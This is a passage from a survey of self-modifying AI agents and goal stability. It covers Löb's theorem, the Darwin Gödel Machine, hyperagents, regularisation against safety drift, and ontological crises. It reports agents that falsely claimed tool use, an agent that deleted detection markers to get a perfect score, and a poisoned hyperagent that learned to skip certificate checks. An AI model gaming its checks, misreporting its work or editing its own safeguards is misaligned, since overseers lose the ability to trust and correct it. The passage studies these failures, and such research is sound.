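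A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty whenever a rewrite keeps a proof searcher that uses the old axioms, and so does an agent dealing with an unfamiliar agent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that a machine can't trust another agent's proofs in this way even if it knows that the other agent reasons correctly in the same system.

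A parent can, however, trust a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, but each successor must reason at least one level lower than its parent. An agent that started at T₁₀₀ and rewrote itself once a day would reach T₀ in 100 days. By then it might be much faster and know far more about the world, but it could no longer approve any successor that relied on proofs.

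### Ways round the obstacle

*Tiling Agents* describes two ways to keep the chain going. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a write-up of a MIRI workshop, compares them with later proposals.

The first is Marcello's Waterfall, named after Marcello Herreshoff. It replaces the finite ladder of theories with an endless sequence, in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor that uses the next. Its weakness is procrastination. Suppose an agent's goal is for somebody to press a button at some point, no matter when. The agent trusts its successor to make sure the goal is met, so it sees no need to press the button today. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button.

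A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids this by having each theory assume only that the next is consistent, not that everything the next one proves is true. That is enough for a goal like "the pressure never exceeds the limit". If the pressure did exceed the limit at some step, a simple calculation would show it, so a theory that had proved otherwise would be inconsistent. The assumption is too weak for a goal like "somebody eventually presses the button", because a consistent theory can prove that something will happen when it never does. The agent can therefore trust its successors to avoid disasters but has no guarantee that they will get things done later, which gives it a reason to press the button now.

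Both waterfalls also require the agent to move to a new theory at each step, so it can trust a slightly altered successor but not an exact copy of itself. The workshop notes report that most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would choose to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe if they carry on. A waterfall agent avoids this by rewriting itself every time it examines its own code, which is undesirable in a method meant to provide stability.

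The second approach in *Tiling Agents*, parametric polymorphism (later "model polymorphism"), lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the agent tries to guarantee its goal for the next κ steps. If its successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1. This is enough because one step passes during the handover, so the successor only has to cover κ − 1 steps. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the agent accepts a slightly weaker statement than the one the successor proved. The agent also can't justify procrastinating, because κ might be small and it can't count on having time later.

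The guarantee covers only an unspecified, finite number of steps. A polymorphic agent also trusts copies of itself only about future decisions, not about the present one. If it faces a hard decision and sees a copy in the same position work out the answer, it can't save time by doing what the copy did and must work out the answer again. Fallenstein and Kumar applied the idea in 2015 within HOL, a program for checking proofs. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers their work.

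Trusting one's past self can be just as hard. An agent that runs short of memory might write a theorem in a notebook, read it a week later, and be able to conclude only that it once proved the theorem, not the theorem itself. The workshop notes credit Weaver with a fix in which the agent acts on "φ", "T proves φ" and "T proves that T proves φ" alike, without treating them as the same belief. This lets the agent use its notebook, but it doesn't let the agent trust a successor. The agent can tell that its successor will have a proof some number of steps removed, but not how many steps, so it doesn't know which statement to act on.

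Löb's theorem can sometimes even help. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a chain chooses whether to continue, quit or explode. The agents can use the theorem to prove that their successors will continue, because a proof that they will continue is enough to make them continue. But this depends on the order in which each agent considers its options. If an agent has to consider exploding before it has the right proof about continuing, the self-trust fails. The post concludes that such self-fulfilling loops are not a robust foundation.

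All these agents are also simpler than the ones in the rest of the theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents accept any action they can prove good enough, so they don't maximise utility, as Hibbard points out in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise treats the results on Vingean reflection as covering only limited decision procedures of this sort.

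Later work has mostly tried to relax the logical requirements. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and offers two that stay consistent but weaken some usual assumptions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers replacing proofs with heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that further arguments can revise. A reasoner that uses heuristic arguments might be able to trust itself, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, but nobody yet understands such a reasoner well enough to be sure.

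Researchers have also made progress on agents that maximise expected utility. One recent proof that such agents tile assumes that the agent correctly expects its future self to choose the best action. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows that expectation to be wrong by up to ε and finds that the error carries through to the result without growing, so no self-modification looks better than staying the same by more than ε. This is not yet very reassuring, given what a margin of ε can do over many steps in the model of Tětek and colleagues. The note requires the error to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, in every situation that a modification could lead to.

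Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They study proofs as the best available formal model of reasoning about a mind one can't simulate. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, accepts that how an agent should reason about itself is an open question, but is more sceptical that this is a separate safety problem. MIRI's best evidence that the problem isn't peculiar to formal logic is that many of the same obstacles reappeared in early logics that use probabilities. That seems a good reason not to assume that uncertainty removes the problem, but it has little bearing on systems that don't reason by any explicit logic, including most of those people have built.

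### What a strict prover turns down

Even if Löb's theorem posed no obstacle, an agent that insists on proof would reject most of the improvements it could make. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks "humans cannot do much either" when no proof exists.

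But people improve programs all the time without proving anything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Even a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful, helps such an agent only in some cases, depending on how the developers trained the model and what the agent is working on. A tool designed for one set-up may confuse an agent in another. The designers can find out in an afternoon whether the tool helps by trying it. To prove that it helps, they would need axioms, which nobody has, about how a large neural network responds to a new tool.

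A proof about the world is also only as reliable as its assumptions. If the designers of the chemical plant's controller wrote an axiom that the relief valve always opens, the controller could prove a rewrite safe and still burst the tank. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, since both start from assumed probabilities. This argument doesn't apply to proofs about the agent's own code, where the axioms can be nearly exact. It might therefore be reasonable to require a proof for changes meant to preserve the agent's behaviour, such as a faster way of doing an old calculation. Proofs are much less useful for changes meant to make the agent better at dealing with people or markets.

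### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of requiring a proof. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent edits its own Python code, including its tools, prompts and working methods, but the underlying language model stays frozen. The system archives every version that still runs and can still edit code, and picks the parents of new versions from this archive.

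*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which re-analyses the system's logs, gives the rule for picking a parent. The chance is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c),

where s is the agent's score as a fraction, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while the original agent, at 20 per cent, would start with about 0.05. Once the better agent has ten children, its own weight has fallen to about 0.05 as well, so the system keeps returning to neglected versions.

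In most rounds, a second language model reads the parent's record on a task it failed, including the results of tests the parent never saw, and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, the strongest versions go on to 200.

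After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

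Two comparisons suggest that the gains came from letting modified agents do the editing and from keeping older versions. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent did all the editing, and a single bad change made later improvement harder when the system kept only its latest working version. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. An agent that accepted only changes with an immediate, demonstrable benefit would have rejected both, along with the versions descended from them, including the best agent.

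The system offers no guarantee that the changes it accepts are safe. With 60 tasks and a true success rate of 40 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about 6 percentage points, so a harmful change can easily look like a small improvement. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38 per cent, but it scored only 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. The original agent did about equally well on both, so the difference is probably due to luck or too close a fit to those 50 tasks. Accepting only changes that pass a statistical test with a stated error rate would be a compromise between this approach and proof.

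A test can also fail because the agent changes what the test measures. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used a tool, for example to run tests, when they hadn't. The researchers detected false claims using markers that the software printed around genuine tool use. Some versions made real progress, but one got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found no false claims. This resembles the delusion box of Orseau and Ring, except that no agent had to arrive at it by reasoning, because the search tried many edits and kept those that scored well.

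In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers keep the goal outside the agents, in the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents, neither of which the agents can edit in the coding experiments. The system doesn't store a goal that its agents try to protect. The markers, however, were part of the measurement and were in code the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could build in principles for the system to follow, but think it would be difficult to give it a reason to keep them. They mention one option, an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

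### The successors

Newer systems can modify more of their own improvement process. In the original system, a fixed, handwritten procedure produced the suggestions for improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, whereas one that gets better at writing poetry doesn't. A "hyperagent" therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in a single program that can rewrite both.

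Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, and better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also invented ways to keep records of what had worked, and what they learned about improving themselves on those two tasks carried over to grading mathematics. The language model and the evaluation stayed fixed throughout, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change these too, and they report a preliminary attempt at letting it change how parents are chosen. A system that could edit its own evaluation could raise its score without getting better at its task, like the chess program that found it could set its utility to 1.

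In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues question how parents are chosen. They find that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so they judge each agent by the performance of its whole line of descent. Like the original target theorem, this method compares long-run results. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that knew the true value of each line could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to get more information from each test by comparing how different agents attempted the same task, to find traits worth passing on.

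None of these refinements helps if the system learns the wrong thing from the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned a hyperagent's benchmark so that some tasks used self-signed security certificates, which a secure program would normally reject. The part of the system that proposes changes added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

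## Restricting what the agent may learn or change

Roesner and Kohno could teach a hyperagent to skip security checks because the system was free to rewrite its own standing instructions. A designer can restrict that freedom in advance so that the agent cannot consider certain harmful changes. The strictest method freezes the whole agent. Looser ones freeze only the part that holds the goal, penalise movement away from the old parameters or behaviour, or limit how complex the learner can become.

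### Freezing everything

Preventing an agent from changing also prevents changes to its goal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that most AI models are nearly fixed once their developers release them. The developers train a network by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and then leave the weights alone.

An agent whose weights are frozen loses whatever it would have learned later. A frozen medical assistant will keep recommending a drug after regulators withdraw it, unless someone adds the news to its prompt. An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own tools and prompts while the underlying language model stayed frozen, so designers would have to freeze the tools and prompts too. If Omohundro is right that a capable system barred from editing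 itself would build a proxy to act for it, designers would also have to restrict what the system can build.

### Freezing only the goal

A less drastic plan is to freeze the goal in a separate module and let the rest of the agent learn. But the module's only input is a description of the world that the rest of the agent supplies, so its scores can change when learning changes that description.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, derive this for a single layer of a neural network. The layer takes an input h, multiplies it by its weights W, and applies a fixed function f to get its output y = f(Wh). Suppose later training changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh. The output then changes by approximately

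Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔWh₀),

where the zeros mark the values before training, f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Freezing the layer makes ΔW zero, which removes the second term in the brackets. The first term, W₀Δh, remains.

For example, suppose a frozen module rates how dangerous a request is. It multiplies a signal for weapons by 0.8 and a signal for hostile intent by 0.4, and the agent refuses if the total is above 0.5. A request for help with a bomb at first produces signals of 0.9 and 0.5, for a total of 0.92. After the agent trains on chemistry homework, its earlier layers produce signals of 0.4 and 0.3 for the same request. The total is now 0.44, so the agent helps, even though the module's weights haven't changed.

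Designers could adjust the module to suit the new signals, but then it would no longer be frozen, and somebody would have to decide what the goal means in the agent's new concepts. They could freeze the concepts as well, but that would prevent the agent from improving its model of the world.

Peng and colleagues confined weight updates to directions that barely affect the model's response to a set of harmful prompts, and penalised changes in the internal features associated with refusing. They tested these restrictions on four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, while training them on harmless tasks such as classifying film reviews and solving school maths problems. After ordinary training, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 52 per cent of malicious prompts on average. With both restrictions, it did so for 11 per cent and was just as accurate on the new tasks.

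Either restriction alone also helped considerably, and restricting only the weights worked better than most earlier defences. The derivation therefore shows that frozen weights can fail, but not that they usually do. Larger training steps weakened even the double restriction, raising the share of unsafe answers from 35 to 68 per cent. The method also relies on a collection of harmful prompts, so protecting a broader goal in the same way would require examples of everything that goal covers.

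### Penalising distance from the old agent

Designers can also allow every change but make the large ones expensive. The best-known method of this kind is a response to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill abruptly when it trains on a new one. Training on the new task alters weights that the old task needed. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, in which the network learns the new task by minimising

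L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i is a weight, and θ*_i is its value after training on the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much performance on the old task would drop if that weight changed. The designer chooses λ to set how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues liken the penalty to springs that pull each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to the old task.

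Suppose the learner has only one weight, θ. The old task works best at θ = 0 and the new task at θ = 1, each task's error is half the squared distance from its best value, and F = 1. The learner then minimises ½(θ − 1)² + (λ/2)θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the weight stops at 0.25, a quarter of the way from the old task's best value to the new one's.

Because the errors are squared, a partial move gives the learner a more than proportional share of the benefit. If it makes a quarter of the full move, it gets 44 per cent of the possible improvement on the new task and avoids 94 per cent of the damage to the old one. With λ = 1 it moves halfway, and both figures are 75 per cent. No value of λ gives the full improvement on the new task while avoiding all the damage to the old one.

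A large network can avoid this trade-off because it has many weights and usually many ways to do a task. If a second weight could serve the new task equally well and had F = 0, there would be no penalty for changing it. The learner could move that weight as far as the new task required and leave the first one alone.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed pattern. When the penalty was equally strong for every weight, the network forgot less but couldn't learn the second task properly. When F set the strength for each weight, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title and found that the method greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed learning. In the original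 study, the method also helped an agent that played ten Atari games in turn and could score up to 1 point per game. Without the penalty, its total stayed below 1, but with the penalty it learned several games.

### What the penalties save and cost in language models

A language model can lose its safety training in the same way that it can lose an old skill. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and want that habit to last, although it isn't a terminal goal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then trained it on harmless maths or coding problems. Afterwards, they measured how often it complied with harmful requests and how many problems it could solve. All figures are percentages.

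| Method | What it penalises | Harmful requests met after maths | Maths solved | Harmful requests met after coding | Coding solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Moving important weights | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | Changed internal responses to the new data | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
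| Dark experience replay | Changed outputs on stored safety prompts | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

Elastic weight consolidation protected the model's safety training during the coding task but removed more than half of its coding ability. In the maths task, it had little effect on either safety training or maths ability. The two methods that penalise changes in the model's responses did much better, which suggests that restricting changes to the weights is a poor approach.

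The results also depend on which responses the method preserves. When a fifth of the maths examples were harmful, the model trained with learning without forgetting complied with 56 per cent of harmful requests, against 3.5 per cent with replay. Replay keeps a small store of safety prompts, equal to 5 per cent of the new data, so that training continues to reinforce the behaviour the developers want to preserve. However, when a tenth of the maths examples were harmful, the replay model refused 14 per cent of innocent requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary training.

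Shenfeld and colleagues offer an explanation for why weight penalties performed poorly. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers it is given, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. Both methods could reach the same performance on a new task, but the model trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of its earlier abilities. They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method.

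The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to the new task. KL divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every answer, and grows as they diverge. In a small test network, it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The change in weights, weighted by Fisher information as in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for only 58 per cent. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

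The test network had to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the original network, when shown a 4, gives a probability of 50 per cent to "4", 10 per cent to "0", and 40 per cent to odd digits. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers that the network already gives, so it might end up at 83 per cent for "4" and 17 per cent for "0". If every even digit happened to be labelled "0", supervised training would push the network towards 100 per cent for "0". Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but the second would differ much more from the original.

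Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward settles on the fully accurate solution closest to the original model. They also constructed labels with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model, and supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model, whichever training method is used. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics (2026)* gives a related explanation based on a simple model of classification. Even when every example is correct, supervised training also fits the style of the examples, which can shift the boundary between answers the model previously got right.

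Later evidence for the rule is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports it, finding that safety and helpfulness both fell as models moved further from their starting point during maths training, though larger models lost less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that on one of two datasets, models that moved further often forgot less, but this is weak evidence against the rule because the comparison used only six training runs for each combination of model and task.

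The objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) is more fundamental. A model might barely change its answers to new questions while changing its answers to old ones a great deal. Limiting KL divergence on the new task therefore protects the old one only if the two kinds of data are similar. The paper proves that the loss on an old task is at most

B √(H·D/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token. Crucially, D refers to the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, D would have to stay below 0.0002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1. Developers who no longer have the old data can't check this.

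Keeping a model close to its original state can limit how well or how quickly it learns new tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but that the model adapted to the new task more slowly. Developers can adjust this tradeoff by changing the strength of an explicit KL penalty. According to *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a penalty of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but made the models somewhat worse at learning the new task. With a penalty of 0.001, they learned as well as unrestricted models but still forgot a good deal. When this weaker penalty was combined with replay of data resembling the original training data, the models forgot less than a seventh as much as unrestricted ones and learned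 just as well.

How much a restriction impairs learning seems to depend on whether the new material contradicts what the model learned before. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained under a KL penalty on algebra problems, some of which redefined the usual operators. It learned the ordinary problems about as well as an unrestricted model, but scored almost nothing on the redefined ones. When a model learned to answer questions in Faroese, the same penalty slightly raised its score.

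If developers use such a penalty to protect a goal and later discover that the goal was wrong, the penalty will make it harder to correct. The correction will contradict what the model learned before, much as the redefined operators did, and the penalty makes that kind of lesson the hardest to learn. The developers can switch the penalty off if they still control the training.

### Capping how rich the learner may become

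Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) propose a looser restriction that lets the agent change in any direction but limits the range of things it could come to believe. In their paper, originally titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, they study whether an agent that keeps rewriting itself can still learn.

In their model, the agent learns by choosing a predictor, a rule that assigns a label to any input, from some family of predictors. The family's capacity, or VC dimension, is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes above this number, no below it" have a capacity of 1. They can label a single point either way, but given two points, they can't label the smaller one yes and the larger one no. A family is learnable if enough data is guaranteed to bring the learner close to the best predictor in it, whatever the source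 of the data. According to a standard theorem, a family is learnable exactly when its capacity is finite.

Self-modification can change the family itself. Wang and colleagues work out how each of their five kinds of self-change affects learnability:

| Kind of change | Example in a coding agent | Effect on learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Testing and repairing its code instead of writing it once | Can't rescue a family of infinite capacity; harmless in a finite one if the agent still picks the predictor that best fits its data |
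| Representational | Adding code templates or stored memories | Can enlarge the family directly |
| Architectural | Adding a planner or a verifier | Matters only through the predictors it makes available |
| Substrate | Changing the environment in which its code runs | None if the new machine can compute the same things; a switch to a fixed, finite memory can destroy learnability |
| Metacognitive | Revising the rule for approving changes | Can keep the family small by rejecting changes |

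The theorem concerns the agent's reachable family, which contains every predictor the agent could have available after any series of changes that its own utility function would approve. Self-modification preserves learnability if and only if this family has finite capacity.

If the capacity is finite, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every predictor's true error at once, so the agent can trust a good score. If the capacity is infinite, for any amount of data there is a larger set of points that the family of predictors can label in every possible way. The agent could perfectly fit the points it has seen and still know nothing about the rest.

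In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues limited the capacity of each family of predictors that the agent might adopt. In the current version, they limit the capacity of all those families together, because separate limits aren't enough. For example, an agent might have only one predictor at a time but be able to swap it for any other. Each family then has a capacity of 0, because a single predictor can't label even one point in both ways, but the families together include every predictor.

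Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with polynomials. Suppose an agent classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most d times, so the family of polynomials of degree at most d has a capacity of d + 1. If the agent can raise the degree whenever this improves its fit, it can match any labels on 20 points with degree 19, including mistaken labels, and can fit a 21st point by moving to degree 20. Although each family has finite capacity, the agent can keep moving to families of higher capacity without limit.

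Demanding proofs doesn't prevent this, because the agent in the model already makes a change only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. If its utility function rewards a good fit and gives even a small bonus for capacity, and a richer family is always available, the agent can prove that every enlargement is an improvement. It will keep enlarging its family until it can no longer learn reliably. Even without the bonus, the utility function doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop in time.

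The proposed remedy is the Two-Gate rule, under which a change must meet two conditions:

- **Validation:** R̂_V(h_new) ≤ R̂_V(h_old) − (2ε_V + τ)
- **Capacity:** H_new ⊆ G_K(m), where VC(G_K(m)) ≤ K(m)

R̂_V is a predictor's error rate on a separate set of test examples, and h_old and h_new are the predictors before and after the change. For every allowed predictor, the measured error is likely to be within the tolerance ε_V of the true error. The designers choose the margin τ. In the second condition, the agent's new family, H_new, must lie inside G_K(m), a collection of predictors that the designers fix before they see the test results. The collection's capacity can't exceed K(m), a cap that may rise with m, the number of training examples.

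The old predictor's true error may be lower than its measured error by as much as ε_V, and the new one's may be higher by the same amount. A measured improvement of 2ε_V could therefore come entirely from measurement error, but any improvement beyond that is real. So, with high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same test examples for any number of changes because the tolerance covers every predictor in the collection at once.

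The rule also limits the agent to (R(h₀) − R*)/τ changes, where R(h₀) is the true error at the start and R* is the lowest error possible in the collection. With errors of 0.30 and 0.10 and τ = 0.02, the limit is 10.

In practice the agent may be able to make far fewer changes. The tolerance is roughly √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With K = 10, δ = 0.05, 10,000 test examples, and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, the tolerance is about 0.036. Each change must then lower the measured error by at least 0.092, so the agent can make at most two. With a million test examples, it can make at most seven.

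### What the cap protects

Freezing and penalties preserve what the agent already has by giving up some new learning, but the cap can also protect learning. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent that followed the Two-Gate rule made a few early changes and then stopped. Agents without the rule kept enlarging their families, and their predictions on new data got worse, so the restricted agent ended up learning better than they did.

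Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect on an agent's ability to accept corrections. They trained the same classifier with and without a limit on total updating. Accuracy was about 92 per cent in both cases, but the gap between error on the training data and error on new data was nearly twice as large without the limit. They then gave each classifier the same small set of corrections and reported that accuracy on further examples rose by 0.0050 with the limit and by 0.0044 without it. The direction of the difference fits their theory, but the results varied by more than 0.003 in each condition, so a difference of 0.0006 is very weak evidence.

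It is also unclear how much a cap would help today's large models. The theorem's guarantee covers every possible source of data, and real data is usually much easier to learn from than the worst case. Wang and colleagues accept that networks with enormous capacity often learn well, but they worry that an agent that keeps adding capacity may eventually lose this ability. The available estimates of capacity are crude, however. One formula they mention for a common type of network puts it at roughly W log W, where W is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, that is about 160 billion. Estimating every predictor's error to within 0.01 would then take more than a million billion test examples. Using the rule on such a model would require a much tighter estimate that stayed valid as the agent combined several kinds of change.

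The guarantee also assumes training and test examples come independently from the same unchanging source. An agent that acts in the world affects what it sees next, so this assumption would often fail for the agents that most need the rule.

The second lesson is that the theorem protects the agent's ability to learn but not its goal. Omohundro's book-loving agent could adopt the arsonist's goal and still pass both gates if the same change made its predictions more accurate and kept its family within the cap. Its ability to learn could then make it better at burning books.

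The same gap exists if the designers try to express the goal through the test examples. Suppose 1 per cent of the tests concern safety and the agent gets all of them right. A change that makes it fail them all adds only 0.01 to its overall error. If better answers on the other tests lower the error by 0.11, the total still falls by 0.10, which is enough to pass the first gate in the example with 10,000 tests. Designers could add a separate gate for safety, but they would have to know in advance which cases to include.

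Wang and colleagues (2026) also suggest requiring the agent to reject any change that would make it too unresponsive to correction. They would set aside a "plasticity reserve", which is learning capacity that only corrections can use. They admit that the reserve would reduce performance, and compare it to the braking distance a driver leaves. It would help people repair a damaged goal but wouldn't prevent the damage.

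### Guarding the gate

All of this depends on the gates staying in place. The agent's utility function rewards a good fit to the data, and the gates block some changes that would improve the fit, so an agent that can edit the gates has a reason to loosen them. A third gate could protect the first two, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this regress and describe three ways to stop it, though they don't claim to have solved it.

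The designers could make the gate impossible to change. This would end the regress, but it would also make any mistake in the gate permanent. If they set the cap too low, the agent would stay less capable than it could safely be, and if they set it too high, the gate would give little protection.

Something outside the agent could enforce the gate instead, such as a human approver, a limit built into the hardware, or a sandbox in which the agent can only propose changes. For example, if the researchers had kept the markers for false claims outside the code that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit, no agent could have removed them. Outside enforcement can still fail, since an approver can be careless or come to rely on the agent's own account of what a change does.

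The third option is to apply the rule to itself, so that the agent may change the gate only if it can certify that its reachable family will stay within bounds. This is easy for changes such as lowering the cap from 20 to 15 or raising the margin τ, which can't let in anything that the old gate would have kept out. It is much harder if the new gate will approve changes by its own method, perhaps by finding proofs. The agent would then have to trust reasoning that hasn't been done yet, and Löb's theorem limits that kind of trust. An agent restricted to the easy changes could tighten its gates too far by mistake and then have no way to loosen them.

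## When learning changes what the goal refers to

Learning can shift the descriptions that a frozen goal module receives, and it may also remove from them the things the goal is about. Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box, defining utility over the agent's model of the world, exposes an agent to this danger. A better model may divide the world into different things that the old utility function may not score.

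### A goal about atoms in a world without them

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a heating agent whose ontology, the terms in which it describes the world, comes from classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. It can now better predict what will happen in the region, but it can't work out how good any of the predicted outcomes would be.

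De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, in which a goal stated in an old ontology has no clear meaning in the new one. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan. It can't do so by judging each option by its current goal, as the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues would, because that goal assigns no score to a future described in the new terms.

Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent an ontology that never changes, but de Blanc thinks such an agent would not be very powerful. They could also wait until the agent has learned a good ontology and then write the goal in it, but they might not understand an ontology that a machine learned by itself. De Blanc therefore suggests writing the goal in a simple ontology they understand and looking for a systematic way to translate the goal into other ontologies.

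### Translating the goal

De Blanc's method applies to worlds with finitely many states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state, and the agent gets an observation that depends on that state. The agent never sees the state itself. An ontology consists of a list of states and two kinds of table, which give the probable result of each action in each state and the probable observation in each state.

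Let U be the utility function over the old states, and let φ map each new state to the old state it corresponds to. The agent can score a new state by translating it with φ and looking up the old score, which gives it the new utility function U∘φ. If a new state has no exact counterpart, φ assigns probabilities to several old states and the agent averages their scores.

To choose φ, de Blanc asks how well each ontology could simulate the other. He also looks for a map in the opposite direction, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. One can test the pair by translating a new state into the old ontology, using the old ontology to predict the result of an action, and translating that prediction back. The result should match what the new ontology predicts directly. The same test should work in the other direction, and the two ontologies should also predict the same observations.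 The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new tables for the results of action x, A₀ and A₁ are the old and new tables of observations, and D is the KL divergence, summed over all starting states. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms, so the dimensions of the tables don't match. The version above follows his description in words. Each state's counterpart is the state with the most similar role, regardless of name.

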